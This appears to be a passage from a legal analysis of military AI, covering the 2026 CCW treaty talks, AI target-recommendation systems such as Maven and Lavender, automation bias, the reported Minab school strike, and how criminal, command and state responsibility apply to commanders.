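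By 2026 many more governments wanted a treaty. On 22 October, 50 states called for a strict mandate to negotiate one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Guardian. Under an Irish-led plan, experts would have met for 25 days in 2027 and produced a draft protocol that year. The United States largely preferred to let each state impose its own controls in line with IHL. The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and midway through, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. A binding instrument need not be a moratorium or a ban, so these 98 states are not directly comparable with the five of 2015. But the authors' argument that a treaty would lack wide support has clearly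 weakened.

The CCW decides by consensus, so a majority was not enough. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026), who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, describes how the text changed during the week. The expert group had already adopted a weakened report in September. By Thursday evening, the main parts of the proposal to negotiate a protocol were in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed on. Under one heavily qualified sentence, the new instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add rules only "where necessary". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text still contained the word "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and neither was in the text by half past three.

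An instrument that mainly clarified existing law would not in itself conflict with the Dutch advice. The 2015 advice called for a guide that did this, and the 2021 committee also wanted to make existing rules more specific rather than invent new ones. But the committee wanted the result in a binding protocol, and the conference left open whether the instrument would be binding. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that states agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but acknowledged that the secretary-general had hoped for a legally binding deal in 2026. Any one of the convention's 128 parties can still block the accord.

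## AI that recommends targets, and who answers for the attack

The Geneva talks are about autonomous weapons, but in their March 2026 article on Articles of War, Ducheine, Gill, Pijpers and Zwanenburg are more concerned about decision support, including targeting algorithms and data analytics. They say the law must address wider risks to compliance and transparency, as well as the review of new weapons under article 36 of Additional Protocol I.

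The four editors do not explain why weapons reviews fall short, but one reason is that a review takes place before a force uses the system. It can measure how often the software mistakes a lorry for a missile launcher in tests, but it cannot establish whether officers in the second week of a war will have time to check its recommendations, or whether anyone will have kept its data up to date.

The article does little more than identify the problem. It lists accountability, transparency and human control as subjects for research, along with how responsibility divides between operators, commanders and developers. It offers no test for any of these, and the editors say their agenda "does not offer definitive answers". The book's closing chapter, *The way ahead for legal research* (2026), has three pages of suggestions for conducting research. Gill's latest joint work therefore does not specify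 how thoroughly a commander must check a recommendation.

Klonowska and Kwik (2026) draw on the wars in Ukraine and Gaza in their chapter of the book, *Artificial intelligence in contemporary conflicts and the future of military law*. They argue that AI creates problems both for complying with IHL and for holding people to account. They recommend research on the review and verification of systems, the role of private companies, human-machine interaction, targeting patterns, and the ways enemies adapt. In an interview with the University of Amsterdam (2026), Klonowska said, "I think we have already accepted AI's flaws without realising it".

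### Approval without judgment

When software only recommends targets, a person approves each one and so remains even in the narrow loop, but that person may not exercise judgment. The 2015 Dutch report rejected the idea that an operator who merely presses a lit button is enough. It also cited the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argues that people who decide on lethal force need training, information and enough time to think.

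When AI recommends targets, the officers who review them first run short of time. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites reports that US forces recently attacked about 5,000 targets in 96 hours, or nearly one a minute. Grok, a language model made by xAI, reportedly generated 2,000 of them. The Pentagon hopes to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. If fifty officers reviewed them without a break, each would have three minutes per target. In that time, an officer could confirm that the coordinates match the building in the picture, but could not find out who has been using the building this month. The force could employ more officers or approve fewer targets, but it would then lose some of the speed for which it bought the software.

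Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, examine how these systems affect the duty to take precautions. They argue that speed and scale, combined with errors in the systems and biases in their users, could lead to violations of IHL even though the software is only meant to assist. Their paper is a legal analysis of reported uses and does not measure how often violations occur.

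A commander might argue that the law requires only feasible precautions and that only three minutes were available. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) rejects this defence where the force created the time pressure itself by choosing a faster method. Human Rights Watch's argument is convincing for a warehouse or an office block, which will still be there tomorrow, but weaker for a mobile rocket launcher that may drive away in ten minutes, because feasibility also depends on military circumstances.

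Extra time would not help an officer who simply trusts the machine. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to trust an automated system over one's own assessment. According to *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025), this bias grows stronger under pressure and stress, which are normal in war.

The 20-second reviews reported from Gaza are the best-known example. Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, how they used Lavender, a system that marks suspected members of armed groups. According to Human Rights Watch's summary of their account, Lavender produced tens of thousands of names, and in many cases officers confirmed only that the target was male, although they knew the system was sometimes wrong. That check would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male civilian. One officer described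 adding no value except as a rubber stamp.

This evidence is the officers' testimony, not records of what they approved and rejected. The Israeli military describes a different process. According to an article in *JUSTICE*, a journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, the military uses such systems only in the early, intelligence-gathering phase. Other staff then corroborate the information, and legal advisers review the proposed attack. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether the later checks took place, and an outsider can't settle that from the written procedure.

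Deference to the software would matter less if it were reliably better than the people using it. Pentagon data published in 2024, and repeated by Air Force Times, put Maven, the main American targeting platform, at roughly 60 percent accuracy in identifying objects, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. The military has since connected newer language models to Maven, so these figures are a poor guide to its current performance. But they show that a force may rely on a system while it is still less accurate than the people whose work it speeds up.

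Officers may also be unable to see what a recommendation is based on. Suppose a system gives an 87 percent probability that a man belongs to an armed group. The figure might be based on an intercepted order to attack, or on a phone he once shared with a cousin. An officer who can't tell which can't judge whether to trust the figure. Intelligence reports written by people can leave out their sources too, but an officer can usually call the analyst and ask.

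The problem is worse if software declares an attack proportionate instead of only estimating casualties, because a comparison to patterns in earlier data then replaces the commander's weighing. Dorsey (2026), in *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting*, warns that over-reliance on such models may displace the judgment the proportionality rule requires and make civilian harm seem normal.

### The school in Minab

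On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a US strike hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026).

The mistake seems to have begun with an old record. Woodcock and Dorsey recount that people with access to the American target database knew that parts of it relevant to Minab were out of date, and that someone had reportedly questioned the school's classification years earlier. A former analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency said in a documentary that staff were supposed to recheck developed targets every three to five years. In practice, records went much longer without review, and the agency's leaders accepted this.

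American forces were using Maven during the campaign. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that it combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also proposed which unit should strike a target and with what munitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

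Accounts of Maven's part in the Minab strike differ. In March, the sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people and outdated information. Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) relates a September Bloomberg report that officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review had listed overreliance on AI, old intelligence and staffing cuts among the causes. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, the retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but he was not reporting the result of an inquiry.

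These accounts can all be true. The record was wrong before any software used it, and officers working by hand from the same record might have approved the same attack. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that AI turned old data into an attack faster and left fewer chances to notice the error. Minab is therefore weak evidence that AI mistakes schools for military sites, but better evidence that a person can approve a target nobody has verified.

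The military has said little about the strike. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, said in March that the investigation was continuing and that the United States never targets civilians. Central Command, which ran the campaign, declined to comment on the strike or AI's role in it (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In May its commander, Brad Cooper, conceded that the inquiry had linked the strike to an American missile, according to Shalev. When asked about the database, the Defense Intelligence Agency spoke in general terms about its analysts' thorough work, according to The Decoder. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not published them by late October.

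In September, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Its investigators said US forces had acted recklessly, according to Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. Recklessness is also central to the 2015 Dutch report's account of who is responsible when the use of an autonomous weapon breaks the law.

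### Who answers for an autonomous weapon

The Advisory Council on International Affairs and the legal committee rejected the argument, made by Human Rights Watch and other campaigners, that nobody can be held responsible for the mistakes of a weapon that selects its own targets. Somebody decides to deploy the weapon, and that decision is unlawful if they are not sufficiently certain that the attack will respect the three rules. Responsibility therefore shifts to the commander who deploys the weapon, and possibly to the person who activates it. A real gap in responsibility could arise only with a weapon that removed people from the wider loop.

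Criminal liability is simplest when a commander intends to commit a crime with the weapon, and the way it was programmed may help prove that intent. The case is harder when the commander does not want a crime but knowingly accepts a substantial risk that deploying the weapon will result in a war crime. Under Dutch law, such a commander is liable. Conduct that could meet this test includes using a weapon in a kind of situation it was not developed for and leaving it to badly trained operators.

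The International Criminal Court may require more than recklessness. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, its founding treaty, requires intent and knowledge. A person meets this standard for a consequence if they know it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A commander who sees a one-in-five chance that a weapon will attack civilians doesn't know that it will. The authors report that most scholars read the article as excluding recklessness, and that the Court's decisions generally point the same way. They accept that this would leave a gap at the Court, though they think judges could read the article more broadly. They also point out that every national legal system has some form of recklessness. National law closes the gap only where prosecutors are willing to act against their own country's commanders.

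Commanders may also be liable under the doctrine of command responsibility if they knew, or should have known, that their subordinates were committing crimes but did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The paper concludes that a weapon can't be a subordinate in this sense, because nobody can punish a machine. The doctrine still applies when a human subordinate uses the weapon to commit crimes, although it may work badly if the operator understands the weapon much better than the commander.

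A state can also be responsible even if no individual is guilty of a crime. The authors say it must buy weapons from reliable producers, test them, and teach commanders how the weapons work and what risks they carry. They also discuss fitting weapons with data recorders so that investigators can reconstruct what went wrong.

### Following a bad recommendation

This argument is about autonomous weapons. Gill has not said that it also applies to a commander who follows a bad recommendation, so extending it that way is an inference.

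Part of the argument extends easily to AI that recommends targets. A commander who approves a recommended target is deciding on a particular attack, so responsibility doesn't have to shift to an earlier moment. The duty to verify the target applies to whoever plans or decides upon the attack, whether a scout or software suggested it.

Recklessness is more difficult. A commander who knows that one recommendation in ten is wrong and still allows staff only 20 seconds for each has arguably accepted a substantial risk. A second commander trusts the system because headquarters approved it, never asks about its error rate, and does not know that the records are old. This commander may have been careless, but has not knowingly accepted the risk. The 2015 paper first describes recklessness in terms that include what a commander "should have known", but the Dutch test it then gives requires knowing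 acceptance. Under that test, deferring to the system without asking questions could protect a commander.

The reasonable commander standard is stricter, because it also covers information the commander could reasonably have obtained. But Woodcock and Dorsey fear that this standard will weaken if rapid approval becomes normal. They argue that the analysts' warnings suggest commanders should have known of the risk at Minab. Even if they are right, a prosecutor would still have to prove what a particular commander knew. The analysts may have known that the records were out of date, but the officers approving targets had little time and may not have known.

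State responsibility avoids part of this difficulty, because a state answers for the conduct of its whole armed forces. If it connects fast targeting software to a database that its own analysts have called unreliable, it has arguably failed to take the care described in the 2015 paper. It doesn't matter that the analysts and the commander worked in different buildings. But state responsibility sends nobody to prison, and according to the paper, individual victims often struggle to sue a foreign state.

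Command responsibility fits decision support a little better than it fits autonomous weapons, because the officers who review recommendations are human subordinates. But the doctrine applies only if those subordinates commit a crime. If they approve an attack on a school by honest mistake, they have committed no crime, so the doctrine does not make their general liable.

### A moratorium, shared agency or better tools

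Human Rights Watch wants states to stop using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until they have adopted safeguards. These include keeping the speed and number of decisions within what users can mentally handle, and making systems predictable, explainable and traceable. The 2015 paper rejected a moratorium on autonomous weapons partly because so much of the technology is civilian. That objection is weaker here because the proposal restricts a military use and leaves civilian development alone. The phrase "as the basis for" is a bigger problem, because a commander who picks a target from a map that Maven has assembled could say that the map was only background.

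Bode questions the idea that a human decides and a machine merely helps. In her account, agency is distributed between people and systems, whose interaction produces the decision, and a "human in the loop" may be only ornamental. She borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for the person who takes the blame for a decision they barely influenced, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. This is a serious objection to placing all responsibility on the commander, but it doesn't justify placing none there, because staff and intelligence officers have always shaped commanders' decisions too. Bode wants to strengthen human agency and recommends that armed forces map where machines influence decisions. She also suggests that AI may cause fewer problems in processing data than in nominating targets.

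Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* describes supporters' argument that faster analysis could reduce human error and civilian harm, but notes that reports from Gaza suggest AI can make unlawful harm worse. The Pentagon's 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm included instructions to use AI tools to minimise risk, and the department hired about 166 people for the wider effort, according to Lawfare. Public evidence can't yet settle the dispute. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, reviewed reported uses by the United States and in the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, and found it difficult to identify AI's precise role in any particular use of force without privileged access.

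The Minab case suggests that software would be easier to defend if it were used to check targets rather than nominate them. Semafor found that public information showed a school at the site, and that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts want software to compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to examine. A false alarm from such software would waste some of an analyst's time, whereas children may die if software wrongly nominates a school and nobody checks. The law already requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that a school is civilian, and software that looks for reasons to doubt would help them apply that presumption.
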